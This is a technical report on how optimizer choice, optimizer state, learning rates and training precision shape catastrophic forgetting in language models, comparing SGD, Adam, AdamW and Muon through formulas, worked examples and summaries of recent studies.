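# How optimizer choice, optimizer state and training precision affect what a model forgets

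## What an optimizer does and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of earlier abilities or habits during further training on new material. McCloskey and Cohen first formally reported it in 1989, in small networks. It still affects large language models because developers train them in stages, and each stage can erase some of what the model learned before. The new training data are the obvious cause, but the amount lost also depends on the optimizer, which is the rule that turns each batch of data into changes to the network's weights. It also depends on what the optimizer stores between steps, the size of the steps, and the precision of the arithmetic. A description such as "we fine-tuned the model on medical questions" omits all of these details.

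### Training in stages

A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining, the first and longest stage, adjusts the weights on a very large and broad body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them further on a smaller and narrower set. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), that set consists of example prompts with the desired answers. SFT is one of the stages developers use to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

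Both stages work by lowering a loss, a number that is large when the model predicts badly. For language models, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 5%, the loss is about 3.0, and at 50% it is about 0.7. For each small batch of text, the computer works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increased. Moving the weights against the gradient lowers the loss, at least for short moves.

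How far to move, and whether to follow the gradient exactly, is the optimizer's business. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers for language models, describes every one of them as a rule that takes in three things and returns new weights:

$$(\theta_t,\ g_t,\ s_t)\ \longrightarrow\ \theta_{t+1}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient, and $s_t$ is the optimizer state, meaning whatever the optimizer stores from earlier steps. The rule also has settings: the learning rate $\eta_t$, which sets the size of the step, the weight decay $\lambda$, and various constants. The learning rate has a time index because it usually follows a schedule, rising from near zero during a warmup and then falling, either gradually along a cosine curve or after a long flat stretch.

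### The update rules

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has the shortest rule:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t g_t$$

Every weight moves in proportion to its own gradient, and nothing carries over to the next step. SGD with momentum adds a memory. It keeps a decaying sum of past gradients and steps along that sum:

$$u_t = \beta u_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t u_t$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a constant gradient builds up to ten times its size, while gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel out.

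In both rules a weight with a gradient a thousand times smaller than its neighbor's moves a thousand times less. Adam removes most of that difference. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so Adam corrects them before use:

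$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

It then divides the averaged gradient by the gradient's typical size and steps along the result, $a_t$:

$$a_t = \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t a_t$$

The default constants are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Roughly speaking, the first average looks back over ten steps and the second over a thousand. (Language-model training often sets $\beta_2$ to 0.95, which shortens the second memory to about twenty steps.)

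At the first step, after correction, $\hat m_1$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v_1}$ equals its absolute value, so dividing the first by the second moves each weight up or down by almost exactly the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or tiny. This holds approximately at later steps too. Kingma and Ba point out that the learning rate roughly caps the step, and that multiplying all gradients by a constant changes nothing, because the constant cancels. Steps get shorter where successive gradients disagree in sign, since the averaged gradient is then small compared with the gradients' typical size. Only $\epsilon$ in the denominator breaks the cancellation, shrinking the step once a weight's typical gradient falls to around $10^{-8}$.

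AdamW is Adam with a different treatment of weight decay, the practice of shrinking every weight slightly at each step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta_t a_t$$

An older way to shrink the weights was to add a penalty on large weights to the loss. For plain SGD, this is equivalent to shrinking them directly. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the two differ for Adam. The penalty becomes part of the gradient, which Adam divides by the typical gradient size, so weights with large gradients hardly shrink. AdamW applies the shrinkage separately from that division, so all weights shrink at the same rate. In the software most researchers use, that rate is the learning rate times the decay setting. The defaults in PyTorch's *AdamW* are 0.001 and 0.01, so weights shrink by one part in 100,000 per step. Lowering the learning rate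 therefore also slows the decay, even if the decay setting is unchanged.

Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole weight matrices rather than individual weights. Most weights in a language model sit in these matrices, which turn one vector into another. Any change to a matrix can be split into separate directions, each with its own strength (singular vectors and singular values). Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, tracked these strengths in models of up to 2.8 billion weights. In the largest model, they found that the momentum had a single dominant direction, often at least ten times as strong as the others, many of which were near zero. SGD with momentum would step mostly in the dominant direction. Muon keeps the directions but resets their strengths to roughly one, so that each contributes about equally. It does this by repeatedly applying a polynomial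 to the matrix, which gives only an approximate result. After five rounds of the standard polynomial, directions that start below about 0.003 of the total still come out at a tenth of full strength or less.

Magakyan and his co-authors list Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. A Muon run normally uses two optimizers. According to PyTorch's documentation, Muon should be used only for the two-dimensional weight matrices of hidden layers, and a standard method such as AdamW should handle the other parameters, including biases and the table of token embeddings.

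### What the optimizer stores

The state of these optimizers differs in content and in bulk. At 32 bits, each stored number takes four bytes.

| Optimizer | State for each weight | Bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | 0 |
| SGD with momentum | decaying sum of gradients | 4 |
| Adam, AdamW | average gradient, average squared gradient | 8 |
| Muon | decaying sum of gradients | 4 (8 for the weights left to AdamW) |

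Adam also needs the step count to correct its averages. The two averages take eight bytes per weight, while the weight itself often takes only two. Gupta, Celente and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States*, calculate that AdamW's averages fill 64 gigabytes for a model with eight billion weights, about 80% of the memory of an NVIDIA H100 chip. Ranganath counts up to sixteen bytes per weight in a typical AdamW run: two for the weight in a 16-bit format such as bf16, two for the gradient, eight for the state, and four for a 32-bit master copy of the weight that receives the updates.

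To save memory, people sometimes compress the optimizer state or do without it. Storing the state in eight bits instead of 32 cuts its size to about a quarter. Gupta and colleagues found that Muon works even with the crudest 8-bit scheme, which rounds values to evenly spaced levels, but that AdamW runs diverged with it. They attribute the divergence to rounding errors in AdamW's average of squared gradients. AdamW divides by the square root of this average, so a small rounding error can cause a large error in the step.

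Optimizer state and weights are also separate objects on disk. When PyTorch saves an optimizer, it stores the running averages, the learning rate and the weight decay, but not the weights. So someone can easily have a model's weights without the optimizer state or settings used to train it.

### Retention, relearning and lost behavior

In this report, forgetting means a rise in loss, or a fall in score, on earlier tasks after further training. It can be measured in several ways, two of which come from experimental psychology. Retention is performance on the old task after learning the new one. Relearning is the time saved when the learner masters the old task again. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory this way in the nineteenth century.

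Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, applied both measures to small image classifiers. The networks learned to tell apart one pair of image classes, then a second pair, then repeated both in the same order, moving on each time after holding 90% running accuracy for five steps. On handwritten digits, RMSProp (which divides by typical gradient size like Adam but has no momentum) had by far the best retention, while plain SGD did best on relearning. On pictures of clothing, retention was below 0.001 for all four optimizers tested, yet relearning speeds still differed between them. Near-zero retention is therefore weak evidence that nothing of the old task remains in the weights. That caution applies whatever the network's size, though the optimizer rankings may well not carry over from these shallow networks and easy tasks to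 language models.

Losing an ability is also different from losing a behavior. A model that used to translate Welsh and now produces gibberish has lost an ability. If a model starts explaining how to make a nerve agent after previously declining to, it has lost a behavior, though its knowledge may be unchanged. These two kinds of forgetting need different tests. Researchers track abilities through the loss on held-out pretraining text or through benchmark scores, and they track refusal by sending harmful requests and counting how many the model answers. Either measure can change without the other. For example, ordinary pretraining text contains few refusals, so a model could stop refusing altogether with almost no change in its pretraining loss.

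Nearly all the evidence on how optimizers affect forgetting comes from pretraining loss or benchmark scores, so conclusions about refusal require measuring refusal separately.

Pretraining loss can be compared by its final value or by its rise during fine-tuning, and the two can rank models differently. If one model's loss goes from 3.00 to 3.20 and another's from 3.15 to 3.25, the first has forgotten twice as much but still predicts ordinary text better. Comparisons between models with different pretraining often use the final loss, because it describes the model a user gets. Comparisons between fine-tuning methods on one base model can use either, because the starting loss is the same.

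### Why the direction of the change matters

A short calculation connects the optimizer to the amount forgotten. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, set it out as follows. Let $\theta$ be the pretrained weights, $\Delta$ the total change that fine-tuning makes to them, and $\mathcal{L}$ the old loss, the one that pretraining lowered. For small changes a Taylor expansion gives

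$$\mathcal{L}(\theta+\Delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Long pretraining brings the weights close to a minimum, where the gradient is close to zero, so the middle term drops out. What remains is the forgetting:

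$$\mathcal{L}(\theta+\Delta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa(\Delta), \qquad \kappa(\Delta) = \frac{\Delta^\top H \Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

Forgetting is half the squared distance moved, times the curvature $\kappa$ in the direction of the move. $\kappa$ is at most the largest eigenvalue of $H$, the usual measure of sharpness.

A model with two weights shows how the choice of optimizer can affect forgetting. Suppose the old loss has curvature 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second, and the new task's gradient is 0.01 on the first and 1 on the second. One SGD step with learning rate 0.1 moves the weights by 0.001 and 0.1, which lowers the new loss by about 0.1 and raises the old loss by about 0.005. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, and with a learning rate of 0.099 it also lowers the new loss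 by about 0.1. But it raises the old loss by about 0.5, a hundred times as much, because it moves far along the sharply curved direction, where movement barely helps the new task. If the curvatures are swapped, both optimizers raise the old loss by about 0.5. Which optimizer causes less forgetting therefore can't be determined from the update formulas alone, because it also depends on how the steps align with the curvature left by pretraining.

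For a single layer of the network the same quantity has a more concrete reading. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, replace the Hessian with standard approximations, treating layers separately and keeping only the part that depends on the layer's inputs. Forgetting then becomes proportional to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\Delta W x\|^2\right]$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change to the layer's matrix and $x$ is an input that the layer receives when the model reads old data. A change does harm to the extent that it alters what the layer puts out on old text. A large change that happens to miss those inputs costs little.

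The approximation holds only while the loss is roughly a parabola between the old weights and the new ones, and Watts and colleagues note that flatness near the starting point does not guarantee flatness further away. It also assumes that the starting point is near a minimum of the loss in question. Fine-tuning has already moved a chat model away from the minimum of its pretraining loss, so the middle term may no longer be negligible. For refusal, the relevant curvature would be that of a loss measured on refusals, which cannot be obtained from pretraining text.

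Still, Watts and colleagues tested a prediction of the formula. They pretrained models of 60 million weights with a method that seeks out flat regions by computing each gradient at a deliberately worsened copy of the weights. They then fine-tuned these models and models pretrained with ordinary AdamW on computer code until both reached the same new-task loss. The old loss rose by 0.1 in the flat-region models and by 0.5 in the AdamW models. The flat-region models started with a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss, so a better starting point does not explain the gap.

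### The learning-forgetting frontier

That experiment needs to compare optimizers at the same new-task loss. A model trained with a minute learning rate forgets almost nothing because its weights barely change. Training for longer, or with larger steps, tends to increase both what the model learns and what it loses, so a comparison that ignores learning mostly measures how much each model was trained. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) compares forgetting at a fixed new-task loss in two small models and reports that fine-tuning with Muon-type optimizers caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in one and 2.1 times as much in the other. Part of that difference may come from changing optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning, which is a separate effect.

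A fixed level of learning is not quite enough, since each optimizer has its own suitable range of learning rates, and a value that is sensible for one can be a poor choice for another. Researchers therefore sweep: they fine-tune the same base model many times over a range of learning rates and plot every result as a point, with new-task loss on one axis and old-task loss on the other. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, define the set of outcomes that fine-tuning can reach from a given base model. In simplified notation it is

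$$\{(\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta),\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta)) : \theta \in F\}$$

where $F$ is the collection of models that fine-tuning can make from the base model, and the two losses are those on the new task and on the pretraining text. The learning-forgetting frontier is the lower-left edge of this set, the points that no other point beats on both losses at once. If one method's frontier lies below and to the left of another's, it forgets less at every level of learning. Frontiers can also cross, and then the better method depends on how much new learning the developer wants.

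Li and colleagues did nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, on models of at most 600 million weights. They found that the quality of a base model is a poor predictor of its frontier. At 60 million weights, Muon reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every amount of data, but beyond 2.4 billion tokens of pretraining the AdamW models had the better frontier when fine-tuned on mathematics.

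Sweeping the learning rate can reverse a conclusion about which method forgets less, as it did for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. They compared the two methods using only the learning rate at which each learned best. Liu and colleagues reproduced this result when they chose learning rates the same way. But when they included all the learning rates in their grid and the intermediate checkpoints of each run, they found that for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less if its learning rate is lowered.

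The frontier is the right tool for comparing optimizers, but it is less useful for judging a particular released model, which is one point in the set and may lie well inside the frontier. A developer who tuned the learning rate only for performance on the new task had no reason to aim for the part of the frontier where forgetting is low.

Training loss doesn't show how much a model has forgotten, because it measures only the fit to the new data. A network with millions of weights can fit the same data in many ways, at different distances and in different directions from where it started. Two runs on identical data can therefore end at the same loss and keep different amounts of earlier behavior. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found this for small models that differed only in learning rate. The training settings can't be inferred from a description of the data or from the final loss,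 and the weights file normally contains no record of them. Anyone who can run the old tests before and after fine-tuning can measure the forgetting, but outsiders often have only the fine-tuned model.

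## Adam compared with SGD

SGD concentrates an update on the few weights with the largest gradients, while Adam spreads it almost evenly over all weights, including the many that hardly affect the new task. A 2021 study found that small networks usually forgot more when trained with Adam, and it recommended plain SGD instead. Experiments on language models have since given mixed results, and a small calculation shows why either optimizer can cause less forgetting.

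### A worked example

Consider a model with 1,001 weights. On the new task, one weight has gradient 1 and the other 1,000 have gradient 0.001 each. To compare the optimizers at equal learning, scale each update until its first-order gain is 1. This gain is the fall in new-task loss that the gradient predicts: each weight's gradient times the distance it moves, added up over all weights. The scaling fixes the learning rate:

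$$\text{SGD:}\quad \eta\,(1^2 + 1000\times 0.001^2) = 1 \ \Rightarrow\ \eta \approx 0.999$$

$$\text{Adam:}\quad \eta\,(1 + 1000\times 0.001) = 1 \ \Rightarrow\ \eta = 0.5$$

SGD therefore moves the first weight by 0.999 and each of the other 1,000 by about 0.001. Adam's first step moves every weight by 0.5, and half of its gain comes from the first weight and half from the others combined.

The forgetting cost is half the sum, over all weights, of the old loss's curvature $h_i$ times the squared movement $\Delta_i^2$. If the curvature is 1 everywhere, the costs are

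$$\text{SGD:}\ \tfrac12 \times 0.999^2 \approx 0.5, \qquad \text{Adam:}\ \tfrac12 \times 1001 \times 0.5^2 \approx 125$$

Now suppose the old task depends heavily on the first weight, whose curvature is 10,000:

$$\text{SGD:}\ \tfrac12 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.999^2 \approx 4{,}990, \qquad \text{Adam:}\ \tfrac12\,(10{,}000 + 1000)\times 0.5^2 = 1{,}375$$

As the first weight's curvature changes, SGD goes from causing 250 times less forgetting than Adam to causing more than three times as much. The two cause equal forgetting when that curvature is about 334.

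Neither optimizer takes the best possible step in the second case. For a given gain on the new task, the step that causes the least forgetting moves each weight in proportion to $g_i/h_i$, its gradient divided by its curvature, and here the forgetting would be about 455. SGD takes this step when the curvature is the same for every weight, and Adam takes it when each weight's curvature is proportional to the size of its gradient. But both use only the new task's gradients, which may be unrelated to how sensitive the old task is to each weight.

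The example covers only the first step and treats each weight separately. In a real network, the effects of different weights interact, so a thousand small changes can reinforce or cancel one another.

Gradients this uneven occur in practice. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* reports that AdamW beat SGD by large margins on image models whose first layer, the embedding layer, had much larger gradients than the rest. Freezing that layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, made SGD slightly better than AdamW. The benchmarks measured accuracy on the new tasks, often on images unlike the training images, so they did not measure forgetting directly. Still, the improvement from freezing suggests that SGD did worse because it moved one small group of weights too far. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting under Adam to the way it enlarges small gradients on tokens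 that rarely appear in the new data.

### Small networks trained from scratch

The recommendation to avoid Adam comes from Ashley and colleagues. Besides the digit and clothing tasks already described, they used two simulated control problems, Mountain Car (an underpowered car rocking up a hill) and Acrobot (a double pendulum swinging itself upright), where the network predicted how many steps remained until the goal. They compared SGD, SGD with momentum, RMSProp and Adam, training networks with one or two hidden layers on one example at a time.

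The control problems have no separate first and second task, so retention and relearning do not apply to them. Ashley and colleagues therefore added two other measures, which they also applied to the image tasks. Pairwise interference is the change in error on one example after an update on another. Activation overlap measures how much two examples activate the same hidden units.

The optimizers could be ranked eleven times across the four measures and four testbeds. The table shows how many times each optimizer came first or second, counting ties. It also gives relearning scores, calculated here by dividing the average number of steps needed to learn the first pair of classes by the average number needed to relearn it. A score above 1 means that relearning was faster.

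| Optimizer | Relearning, digits | Relearning, clothing | First or second, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2.03 | 0.77 | 9 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.88 | 0.52 | 6 |
| RMSProp | 1.22 | 0.45 | 6 |
| Adam | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1 |

With Adam, the networks took 83 steps on average to learn the first pair of digits and 136 to relearn it, so relearning was slower than starting from random weights. With SGD, they took 106 steps to learn it and 52 to relearn it. The networks learned roughly the same amount with each optimizer, because they had to reach the same accuracy before the task changed.

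Adam differs from SGD in its momentum and its division by gradient size, and the results on digits suggest that momentum contributes more to forgetting. RMSProp, which divides by gradient size but has no momentum, had the best retention of the four optimizers. For SGD with momentum, the relearning score on digits fell from 1.15 with a momentum coefficient of 0.81 to 0.88 with 0.9 and 0.31 with 0.99. But Ashley and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed while they varied the coefficient, and a higher coefficient also makes the steps longer. Under a constant gradient, steps grow to be ten times as long with 0.99 as with 0.9, so some of the harm may have come from step size.

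Retention and relearning disagreed on digits, and that was not the only disagreement among the measures. In Mountain Car, plain SGD had the worst pairwise interference of the four optimizers, and Adam tied for the best. Ashley and colleagues still advised using SGD without momentum when in doubt, but they left open whether their results would extend to deeper networks and harder problems.

### Supervised fine-tuning of language models

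Changing the optimizer does not reliably prevent forgetting in language models. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. In their main run, accuracy on the earlier questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

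They repeated the experiment with different optimizers and learning rates, and the forgetting persisted. A fair ranking of optimizers in this setting would compare old-task accuracy once each run had learned the same share of the new answers. Counting the steps until accuracy falls would be misleading, because SGD and AdamW steps can differ greatly in length, and shorter steps slow both learning and forgetting.

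Zheng and colleagues' main run also suggests that a collapse in accuracy is an unreliable measure of lost knowledge. They took checkpoints from the training on new people, briefly retrained them on half of the original questions, and tested them on the other half, whose answers the retraining could not supply. Accuracy still returned to nearly 100% for the early checkpoints and 96% for the last one. The model had kept most of the facts but stopped producing them in response to questions. This resembles the difference between retention and relearning in the small networks, and here too an optimizer could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

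Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tested SGD at a wide range of learning rates in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, each in many paraphrases. They tested it on those facts, on other general-knowledge questions (NaturalQuestions) and on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table shows their results for full fine-tuning with SGD. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

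| SGD learning rate | New facts, F1 | NaturalQuestions, F1 | Mathematics, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 to 0.00005 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12 |

Lin and colleagues report that SGD forgot less than AdamW in these runs but also learned less. With AdamW, the model scored above 0.7 on the new facts and lost 89% of its NaturalQuestions score. Their summary fits the lower learning rates, but at a learning rate of 0.2, SGD also lost about nine-tenths of the NaturalQuestions score and still learned less than AdamW. At 0.02 it kept more and learned less, as any optimizer tends to with smaller steps. Showing that SGD forgets less for the same amount of learning would require AdamW runs that stop at 0.56 or 0.65 on the new facts and have forgotten more than SGD did at those scores.

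Lin and colleagues proposed a method that replaces one layer of the network with a table of a million memory slots and trains only the slots that the new text uses heavily and ordinary text uses rarely. Switching from AdamW to SGD reduced forgetting further with this method, but full fine-tuning and LoRA did not show a similar benefit. The researchers suspect that momentum, weight decay and per-weight step sizes interact badly with sparse updates. Momentum and weight decay, for example, can both move a weight whose current gradient is zero, which defeats the purpose of training only a few slots.

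Liu and colleagues compared the full tradeoff between learning and forgetting for SGD and AdamW, using a GPT-2 model pretrained with AdamW. SGD forgot considerably more than AdamW when both had learned the same amount.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Developers usually use AdamW for this too. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced it with plain SGD in models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights, with almost no loss in performance. In six comparisons on mathematics and science benchmarks, SGD's average score was higher in five, by at most 2.6 points, and 1.4 points lower in the other. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so it is safest to treat these results as a tie. The share of programming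 problems solved at the first attempt was 8.7 percentage points higher with SGD.

In the runs on Qwen models, AdamW changed between 8% and 13% of the weights, while SGD changed between 0.01% and 0.16%. These figures count only changes larger than 0.00001.

Mukherjee and colleagues explain SGD's success with two measurements taken during AdamW training. In supervised fine-tuning, the accumulated momentum pointed in almost the same direction as the next gradient, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. In reinforcement learning the similarity was −0.007, so momentum was of little use. The standard deviation of typical gradient sizes across weights was also 22 times smaller in reinforcement learning, from which they concluded that Adam's division by gradient size matters less there.

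That second argument is weaker, because if all gradients are smaller in reinforcement learning, their standard deviation shrinks even though they are no more alike. The gap between Adam and SGD depends on the ratios between different weights' gradient sizes, and these were still large. Mukherjee and colleagues also calculated AdamW's effective learning rate for each weight, which is the nominal rate divided by the weight's typical gradient size. It ranged from about 0.1 to 100, with most weights between 1 and 10.

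The same figures help explain why SGD changed so few weights. Its learning rate was 0.1, 10 to 100 times lower than the effective rate of most weights under AdamW, so most weights took far smaller steps with SGD. Many of those steps were rounded away in the 16-bit format or fell below the threshold for counting as a change, and the learning happened in the few weights with large gradients.

A model with 99.99% of its weights unchanged may still have forgotten a lot. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that such sparse updates may help explain why reinforcement learning tends to forget less than supervised fine-tuning, but their experiments did not measure forgetting. In the worked example, SGD moved essentially one weight but did more harm to the old task than Adam, which moved all 1,001, because the task was sensitive to that one weight. In supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation experiments,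 Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, used three measures of how far the weights moved and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. Finding out whether SGD preserves more during reinforcement learning will require testing the old abilities.

### Why the studies disagree

Learning rates are probably the largest source of confusion. Multiplying all the gradients by a constant does not change Adam's updates, as Kingma and Ba pointed out, but it does change SGD's. A suitable rate for SGD therefore depends on details such as whether the software sums or averages the loss over tokens. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a study of teaching language models new facts, uses SGD rates between 0.000000002 and 0.0000002. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, even 0.00005 had no visible effect. Mukherjee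 and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their SGD runs, 100,000 times their rate for AdamW. A researcher who tries SGD at rates usual for AdamW may see almost no forgetting because the model has barely changed.

The choice of learning rate can reverse a finding. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examines how a student model picks up a teacher's trait, such as a liking for some animal, from training examples that seem unrelated to that trait. An earlier study had reported no transfer when SGD trained all the weights at an unstated learning rate. With a tuned rate, the trait did transfer. With LoRA instead of full-weight training, SGD's best rate was several hundred times AdamW's.

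Tuning each optimizer only for the new task does not solve the problem, because settings that perform about equally well on that task can forget different amounts. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights to use software tools. Two of their settings differed by about 1 percentage point in accuracy on the new task but by 9 points on older abilities. The setting that retained more had a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Earlier papers had concluded that supervised fine-tuning forgets badly while self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs, does not. When Joshi and colleagues tuned both methods for learning and retention together, supervised fine-tuning was competitive on two of three tasks. Such tuning could also shrink a gap between SGD and Adam, particularly if each was tested at only one learning rate. Ashley and colleagues, for instance, chose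 the rate at which each optimizer got through the image tasks fastest.

Batch size also differs between the studies. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that when training language models on a fixed amount of text, SGD did poorly with large batches, came closer to Adam as batches shrank, and could beat it with small ones. Ashley and colleagues trained small networks on one example at a time, which may have favored SGD. Lin and colleagues used batches of 64, and Mukherjee and colleagues used 256. The batch-size result is about how well the optimizers learn, so applying it to forgetting is a guess.

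How much a language model appears to forget also depends on the test. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the forgetting showed up in tests that require written output, such as code, mathematical solutions or refusals, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. Two studies could therefore disagree about the same fine-tuned model if one used multiple-choice questions and the other asked for written answers.

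Finally, the networks had different training histories. In their 2021 study, Ashley and colleagues started from random weights and compared using SGD for every task with using Adam for every task. In a typical language-model experiment, the old knowledge comes from a long pretraining with AdamW, and SGD is used only for fine-tuning. The GPT-2 experiment thus compared two ways of continuing to train a model pretrained with AdamW.

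A model's size and earlier training also limit what any optimizer can preserve. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports on models with six million weights that learned Spanish under a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight had little spare capacity and could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. All of these runs used AdamW, so they don't show whether SGD would have used the spare capacity better.

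Pretraining a language model with SGD and then fine-tuning it with each optimizer would help separate SGD's own effect from the effect of switching optimizers. The batch-size results suggest that this experiment is feasible, at least for small models trained in small batches.

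## How Adam enlarges small gradients on rare tokens

When developers train a mostly English model further on Korean text, thousands of English tokens stop appearing as correct answers. Each still receives a tiny gradient that lowers its score, and Adam turns that gradient into a nearly full-sized step. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models by freezing the weights most exposed to this effect. In seven models, they prevented 39% to 68% of it by raising epsilon, the small constant in Adam's denominator, only in the output layer.

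### From a small gradient to a full step

At each position in a text, the model condenses what it has read into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. Every token $t$ in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its output embedding $w_t$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the token's score $z_t$, and the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities:

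$$z_t = h^\top w_t, \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the token that actually comes next is $y$, the gradient for token $t$'s output embedding is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \left(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y]\right) h$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Each step therefore raises the correct token's score and lowers the rest. Training pushes a token that occurs in the new data up at some positions and down at others, but it only ever pushes an absent token down. The push is weak, because the model already gives that token a low probability, perhaps one in ten million. But it comes at every position.

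With a steady gradient $g$, Adam's averages settle at $g$ and $g^2$, so each step is the following fraction of the learning rate:

$$\frac{|g|}{|g| + \epsilon}$$

| Steady gradient | $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ (default) | $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ | $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 91% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 99.9% | 50% | 9% |

Suppose the hidden state has 2,000 entries of size 1 and Adam's learning rate is 0.0001. If a step moves every weight in a rare token's embedding by 91% of the learning rate, in the direction opposite to the matching hidden-state entry, the token's score falls by about 0.18. After six such steps, the token has about a third of its former probability, and the loss is about 1 higher wherever that token comes next in old text. Six SGD steps with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the score by about 0.0001. Under Adam, real scores fall more slowly than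 in this example because hidden states differ from one position to the next.

The constant direction of the steps matters as much as their size. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that under Adam, a persistent gradient moves a weight in proportion to the number of steps, while a gradient of random sign moves it in proportion to the square root of that number. After 10,000 steps, the distances are about 10,000 and 100 step lengths. Han and colleagues tracked weights over 120 steps and found that those with the smallest gradients moved the most consistently. These weights' final distance from the start was 67% to 90% of the path they traveled, compared with about 9% for a random walk.

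Input embeddings, which represent the tokens a model reads, do not drift this way because they get a gradient only when their token occurs. In the five models with separate input and output tables, 35% to 51% of the input weights received no gradient during the Korean training, while every output weight received one.

SGD also pushes absent tokens down, but it leaves the average output embedding where it is, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the gradients of all output embeddings therefore add up to zero at every position. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) showed that Adam moves the average because it divides each token's gradient by a different amount. In models of 125 to 760 million weights pretrained with Adam, the average embedding was 63% to 82% as long as a typical one. When all tokens shared one averaged denominator, it was 1% to 3% as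 long. The study did not test forgetting. The damage in further training comes from rare tokens sinking relative to common ones, since a shift common to all tokens would change every score equally and be harmless, leaving the probabilities unchanged.

The weights of the retrained models fit this account. Han and colleagues found that 66% to 81% of the movement (measured as squared distance) was along a single direction for tokens absent from the Korean data, compared with 3% to 13% for tokens that occurred at least 1,000 times. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) uses the same kind of shared direction to detect tokens that very rarely appeared in a released model's training data.

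### Freezing weights and raising epsilon

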